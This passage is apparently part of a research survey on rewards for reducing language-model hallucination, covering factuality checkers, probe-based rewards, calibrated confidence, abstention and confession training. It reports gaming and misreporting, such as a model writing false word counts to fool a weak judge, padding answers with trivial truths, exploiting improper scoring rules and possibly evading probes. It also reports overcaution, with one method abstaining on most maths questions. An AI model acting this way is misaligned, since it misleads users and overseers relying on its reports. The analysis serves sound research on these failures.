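Other groups have had less success with these methods. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with the VERISCORE and no-contradictions rewards, and scored them out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy per claim with the number of supported claims. Llama-3.1-8B gained more than six points with either reward and Qwen3-14B gained one or two, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B changed by less than a point. Qwen3-8B's score should have risen clearly if the model had dropped false claims and kept true ones, the result Chen and colleagues reported.

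Luo and colleagues were comparing these rewards with their own method, so they may have tuned the rewards less carefully. Their method uses checked claims to teach the model to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, then answer from the reliable ones. It raised the score of every model they tested, by 2.6 to 10.3 points.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods and couldn't fully reproduce any of them. They confirmed that the *FLAME* method of Lin and colleagues improved accuracy, but not that it did so without making the model less helpful. A judge preferred the accuracy-trained model to an ordinarily trained one in 37.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models in the same way, none was substantially more accurate than the original model.

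This is weaker evidence against the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* than it sounds, because Amatya and colleagues gave it a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added parameters. In that method's original set-up, accuracy on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Longer training might have produced the published gain. They also didn't test the no-contradictions reward. Still, the published improvements evidently depend a lot on the model and the details of training.

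### Reading the reward from inside the model

Checking every claim by web search might be unnecessary if a model's internal activity already indicates which claims are doubtful. Prasad, Watts and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, in *Features as Rewards* (2026). Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to label claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.

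When a probe flagged a claim during training, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error, and their scores formed the main part of the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064.

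The researchers report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of it come from the trained model's ordinary answers. Another 35 come from inserting the model's retractions and corrections into the answer as it writes, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the errors it resolves this way. Without any new training, the original model's hallucinations fell by about 31% when the researchers used the probes and inserted its own corrections.

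The 10% improvement is still encouraging because accuracy per claim rose slightly while the amount of information in each answer and its rated quality barely changed. The model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs.

The probes caught only 56% of hallucinations when the system inserted corrections. Of those they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. A false claim that produces nearly the same activity as a true one will be hard for any probe to detect. Training against probes could also teach a model to avoid detection. Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk by reading the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its score merely by changing its own activations. They found no sign of evasion but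 say heavier training might produce it. Gemini supplied the labels for both training and evaluation, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both.

### Ways to satisfy a checker

A model can avoid errors by making vague claims, such as "Caffeine may affect some runners", which is almost impossible to contradict. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows a number of hedges based on the answer's length and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each extra one. Five extra hedges cut the reward to about 61% of its original value. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) recommends making each claim as precise as the evidence allows. It warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy, so developers should measure how much specific information remains as well as how much has support.

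A model can also easily raise its accuracy per claim by adding trivial truths. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and argues for counting only informative claims that don't repeat one another. Adding trivial truths can also hide a serious error. An answer with four true claims and one invented trial is 80% accurate, but 15 more trivial truths raise this to 95% while the invented trial remains. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model, counters this by grouping similar claims and penalising errors in important claims more heavily.

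Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reward contained claims that were true but didn't address the question. The reward rose with the number of such claims. But 36% was at the bottom of the range for the methods that gave long answers, so their shorter training run doesn't show that this reward made such padding more common.

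It is harder to prevent a model from misleading readers with a selection of true facts. A model could accurately describe the one trial in which caffeine helped and leave out five in which it didn't, and every claim would pass. The trained shopping assistant could similarly mislead customers by praising a product's real strengths. *SoK* treats this as a limit of fact-checking, because readers infer more than the individual statements support. The problem is smaller for arithmetic. One system in the survey uses a logic solver to check financial claims against company filings, and it accepted none of 600 incorrect claims.

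How the checker treats claims it can't settle matters most for invented citations. As in a debate, no document is likely to disprove the Harlow and Petersen trial, so a reward that penalises only contradictions may not penalise the citation. VERISCORE would label it unsupported, but it would give the same label to a real trial that the search missed, which discourages the model from stating obscure truths.

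Chen and colleagues penalised only contradictions, partly to reduce the harm from poor searches. To save time, they collected documents for each prompt before training, by searching with an existing answer to it. If the model then invented something on a subject that answer didn't mention, the documents might not contradict it. Their final tests required evidence for each claim, and the share of unsupported claims still fell a great deal, so this weakness didn't cancel the benefit. They didn't measure invented citations separately.

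### Adding approval back

Factual training can improve a model already trained for human approval. When Tian and colleagues applied it to the chat version of Llama 2, false claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1 and true ones rose from 19.0 to 19.9. The numbers barely changed on medical questions.

Combining the two rewards can help because a judge that reads the whole answer can penalise irrelevant padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adding the judge's preference to the accuracy reward raised the share of answers preferred to the original model's from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines a factual checklist with a reward model for readability and a penalty for overlong answers.

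A reward for completeness can have a larger effect. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist for each question of the points a good answer should cover. They trained Qwen3-4B to cover the points, to avoid unsupported sentences, or both. The combined reward gave 50% of its weight to support, 40% to coverage and 10% to a judge's preference.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing preferred to a fixed competitor's |
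|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The coverage reward more than doubled the amount of factual content and made fully supported answers much rarer, mostly because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. Individual claims did not necessarily become less reliable. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, a 21.4% rate of full support for 16-sentence answers would imply about 91% support per sentence, and a 9.7% rate for 36-sentence answers would imply about 94%. This is only a rough calculation from averages, but Wang and colleagues also found that support per claim changed much less during training than the other measures.

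The combined reward improved on the original model in every column. It did the same for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, except that answers became slightly shorter. Rewarding support alone cut that second model's number of factual sentences from 19.4 to 8.6.

A combined reward can still favour inventions that the checker misses. In the earlier worked example, 30% of the starting model's answers were wrong. Suppose a checker subtracts two points from half of these wrong answers and always misses the other half. If this penalty is the only reward and $\beta = 1$, 23% of the trained model's answers are correct and specific, and 17% are wrong and undetected. If raters also give one point to any specific answer, these figures rise to 36% and 27%.

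The checker therefore keeps approval from rewarding the errors it can detect, but approval still rewards the others. The penalties in the courtroom experiment similarly reduced misconduct without ending it. A developer who measured progress with the same checker would see detectable errors fall from 15% of answers to 4%, but would miss the rise in undetected errors from 15% to 27%.

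## Rewards for stated confidence and for abstaining

If a checker misses an invented fact, the model can still learn to repeat it. Another approach is to reward the model for signalling when it is unsure, either by stating how likely it is to be right or by declining to answer. A model that cites the Harlow and Petersen trial but states that it is 15% sure still makes the claim, but it also gives the reader a reason to check.

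### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A *proper scoring rule* gives the model its best average score when $q$ equals its true chance of being right. Rewarding high confidence alone would not be proper, because the model would do best by always giving 1. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Its penalty is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

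Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this charge with an ordinary reward for correctness:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the rewards for a model with a 40% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
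| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | −0.20 |

A model that states confidence $q$ and has a chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. It does best by stating $q = p$, which gives it an average of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. If the Brier penalty counted double, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn −0.08 on average. A wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would gain by being wrong on purpose. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one causes the same problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards can be exploited this way. It reports that models learn to do so on some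 questions in realistic datasets when the reward allows it, and that safer rewards such as Damani's prevent it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

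| Training reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness got 37% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same score it would have received by claiming certainty every time. Its calibration error on the other tasks also matched what it would have scored by always claiming certainty. Asking this model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement in the last row came from the reward.

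A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that stated 62% confidence for every question and got 62% right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the errors. The calibrated model's confidence was useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but far from reliable. Given one of each, it gave the right answer higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained only on correctness.

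The calibrated model also gave almost as many wrong answers as before. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly reports that most of a model's errors became low-confidence ones after calibration training. Confidence scores reduce the number of false claims only if a reader or a program acts on the scores.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Rewarding abstention directly affects the answers a model gives. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B without documents.

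| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
| 1 for correct, −1 for anything else | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| 1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

This is close to the experiment proposed earlier, in which copies of one model learn from different rewards. When abstentions scored the same as mistakes, the model stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers than after RLHF. So right-or-wrong scoring can teach a model to guess, which Kalai and colleagues' tests couldn't show. RLHF slightly increased wrong answers when the models answered from memory, but slightly reduced them when the models had documents. The questions had short answers, so the results don't show which reward would add more invented detail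 to a long answer.

The abstention reward lowered the share of correct answers in three of the four combinations of model and set-up. The largest drop was from 22.7% to 18.6%, for Qwen without documents. For Llama with documents, the share rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. If abstaining earns $r$, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested three values of $r$ with Llama, on questions like those it had trained on, with documents available.

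| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each correct answer lost. Raising it further to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones, so the higher reward makes sense only where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

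### Letting the user set the threshold

A doctor and a pub quizzer would want a model to reach different levels of confidence before answering, but a fixed reward builds in only one threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the threshold in the prompt and varied the penalty for mistakes to match, as Kalai and colleagues had suggested. The stated threshold had little effect on when the model answered, and the model refused too often even when the prompt set no penalty for mistakes.

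He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the way the GRPO training method adjusts scores within a group of answers. Suppose a group of four contains two wrong answers and two abstentions. The abstentions score 0, and the wrong answers score −1 with a threshold of 50% or −9 with a threshold of 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions +1 at either threshold. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the model could learn very little about the size of the penalty.

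They stopped dividing by the standard deviation and scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties wouldn't destabilise training. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to abstaining on about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. This October 2026 result is among the best so far. A 30-billion-parameter version followed the requested accuracy more closely than one trained with Damani's reward, and scored higher for overall usefulness.

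The method worked much less well on obscure facts, where models are most likely to invent answers. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model's accuracy when it answered was still 37 percentage points below the target on average, about the same shortfall as for a model trained only on correctness. Its overall score was better than that model's, which implies that it declined many more questions, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions come from missing knowledge, so controlling confidence helps less.

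### A confidence for every sentence

A long answer needs more than one confidence score, because a true account of caffeine could surround an invented trial. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to put a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long factual answer. A fact-checking model compared each sentence with evidence and gave it a factuality score $f$ between 0 and 1. The reward for stating confidence $c$ was a rescaled version of

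$$f \ln c + (1-f)\ln(1-c)$$

For a completely false sentence, the reward is −2.3 at 90% confidence, −0.7 at 50% and −0.1 at 10%. The models became better calibrated on three sets of questions. Producing the confidence scores was about 20 times as fast as sampling many answers and checking whether they agreed.

This part of the reward penalises false sentences only when they are given high confidence. An obvious falsehood marked 0 would get the same reward as an obvious truth marked 10. Zhang and colleagues added other rewards, including one for informativeness, to protect the quality of the answers. But a calibration reward alone gives a model no reason to leave out the Harlow and Petersen trial if the model can label the trial doubtful.

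Wu and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, using labels only for the final answers. They first multiplied the step scores to get a confidence for the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though the model rates every step as probably correct. Using the lowest step score instead worked better, because the model had to give at least one step a low score for a wrong solution to get low confidence. Shown one correct and one incorrect step, the trained model gave the correct one higher confidence 79% of the time, up from 62% before training.

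A version that gave one confidence per answer, also trained only on mathematics, showed some of this skill on SimpleQA. It gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56%. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.46, so it probably stated about 50% confidence on average. A reader who relied on these confidences would still trust its invented details far too much.

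### When approval favours certainty

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models rate an answer higher just because it states high confidence. They made two copies of each answer from a standard preference benchmark and added a random confidence score to each copy, between 7 and 10 in one and between 0 and 3 in the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer.

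The effect on trained models was less consistent. After RLHF, models stated high confidence more often, but Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because its accuracy often rose. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two Llama models, both trained on prompts that asked for a confidence score. The one trained with an ordinary reward model had 77.5% accuracy on common-sense questions and a calibration error of 0.22, almost the error it would have had if it had always claimed complete certainty. The one trained with a corrected reward model had 77.1% accuracy and an error of 0.12.

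Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model by training it to score high confidence higher on answers that people had chosen, and low confidence higher on answers they had rejected. This needs no new labels, but it ties confidence to approval instead of truth. If raters like the Harlow and Petersen answer, the corrected reward model will reward the policy for stating it with high confidence.

Later work has mostly used correctness labels and trained confidence separately from other goals. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports better calibration with little or no loss of accuracy across several models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes ReDoubt, a method that trains confidence last, after accuracy.

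The order of training matters because later approval training could undo the calibration. Suppose raters add a bonus of $0.5q$ to Damani's reward, which adds up to half a point for a confident answer. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of $p + 0.25$, so with a 40% chance of being right it would state 65%. If the later stage rewards approval alone, only the penalty for moving away from the earlier model keeps it from always claiming certainty.

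Abstention can disappear in the same way. In the earlier worked example, a model trained with a 3-point penalty for mistakes hedged 80% of the time and gave wrong specific answers 12% of the time. If raters then give one point to any specific answer without checking it, hedges fall to 60% and wrong answers double to 24% at $\beta = 1$. No one seems to have tested this directly with a real model, so how quickly calibration would fade is unknown.

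### Confessions

Another way to keep training for approval from making a model less honest is to reward honesty in a separate output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting to a broken rule doesn't lower that reward.

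In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of the cases where it misbehaved.

In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to put false word counts after its sentences, so the judge caught fewer failures as training went on. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of the failures.

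In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the same weak judge might produce honest confessions. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, it gets more reward on average by trying to fool the judge. In the confession, a lie might also work half the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and easy for the judge to verify. The model gets more reward on average by being honest as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

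Most of the missed confessions occurred because the model failed to detect its own mistake. Confessions, like debate, should therefore work better against deception than against hallucination. A model that wrongly treats the Harlow and Petersen trial as real would not confess to inventing it, though it might list the citation as uncertain.

The confession doesn't change the main answer, whose reward can still include user preferences. Training may therefore keep favouring the invented trial even as the model gets better at confessing it. A user who sees only the answer benefits only if the developer acts on the confession. If the developer penalised the answer for what the confession admits, training would also discourage the model from admitting things. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, and Barak and colleagues say they want to explore ways to improve the main answers too.

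### How people respond to doubt

Developers might avoid all of these methods if users dislike answers that express doubt, and raters' preference for an assertive tone suggests that some do. The evidence on users is mixed. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) with AI answers to search questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people's own answers more accurate, but also made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. Training for approval could easily penalize these hedges for lowering confidence, even though they improved users' accuracy.

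Hedging doesn't always help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without making them more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites one study in which users were more likely to check an answer that expressed uncertainty, and another in which well-judged uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and performance. The difference likely depends on whether the hedges appeared on the doubtful answers. If a model hedges everything, people can only trust all of its answers less. Calibration training should therefore make hedges more useful, but these studies didn't test models trained with the rewards described here.

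### Too many refusals

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested an older method, R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in repeated attempts. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, while the original model had got 83.0% right. A model trained with their own reward avoided this problem, getting 84.6% right and abstaining 2.7% of the time.

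Developers need to measure both kinds of mistake to notice the problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, stop too often as well as too rarely. During training, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for refusing when a search agent refuses too much and raises it when the agent refuses too little. But *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier work on training calibration covered single answers, not an agent's chance of completing a long task.

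### The need for correct labels

Scoring confidence requires knowing whether the answer was right, and a developer who knows that could reward correctness directly. But the developer needs to know this only during training. Afterwards, the model can express doubt about new questions whose answers nobody has checked, and Damani and colleagues found that some of this ability carried over to other tasks.

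Mistakes in the labels also distort the model's stated confidence. Suppose 40% of a model's citations are real, and the checker passes all of these and half of the fakes. The checker then accepts 70% of the citations, and a proper scoring rule trains the model to state 70% confidence. The model would be perfectly calibrated to the checker but would overstate the chance that a citation was real by 30 percentage points. Confession training doesn't need such labels, but its judge still has to recognise an honest report, which is hardest when the model doesn't know it is wrong.
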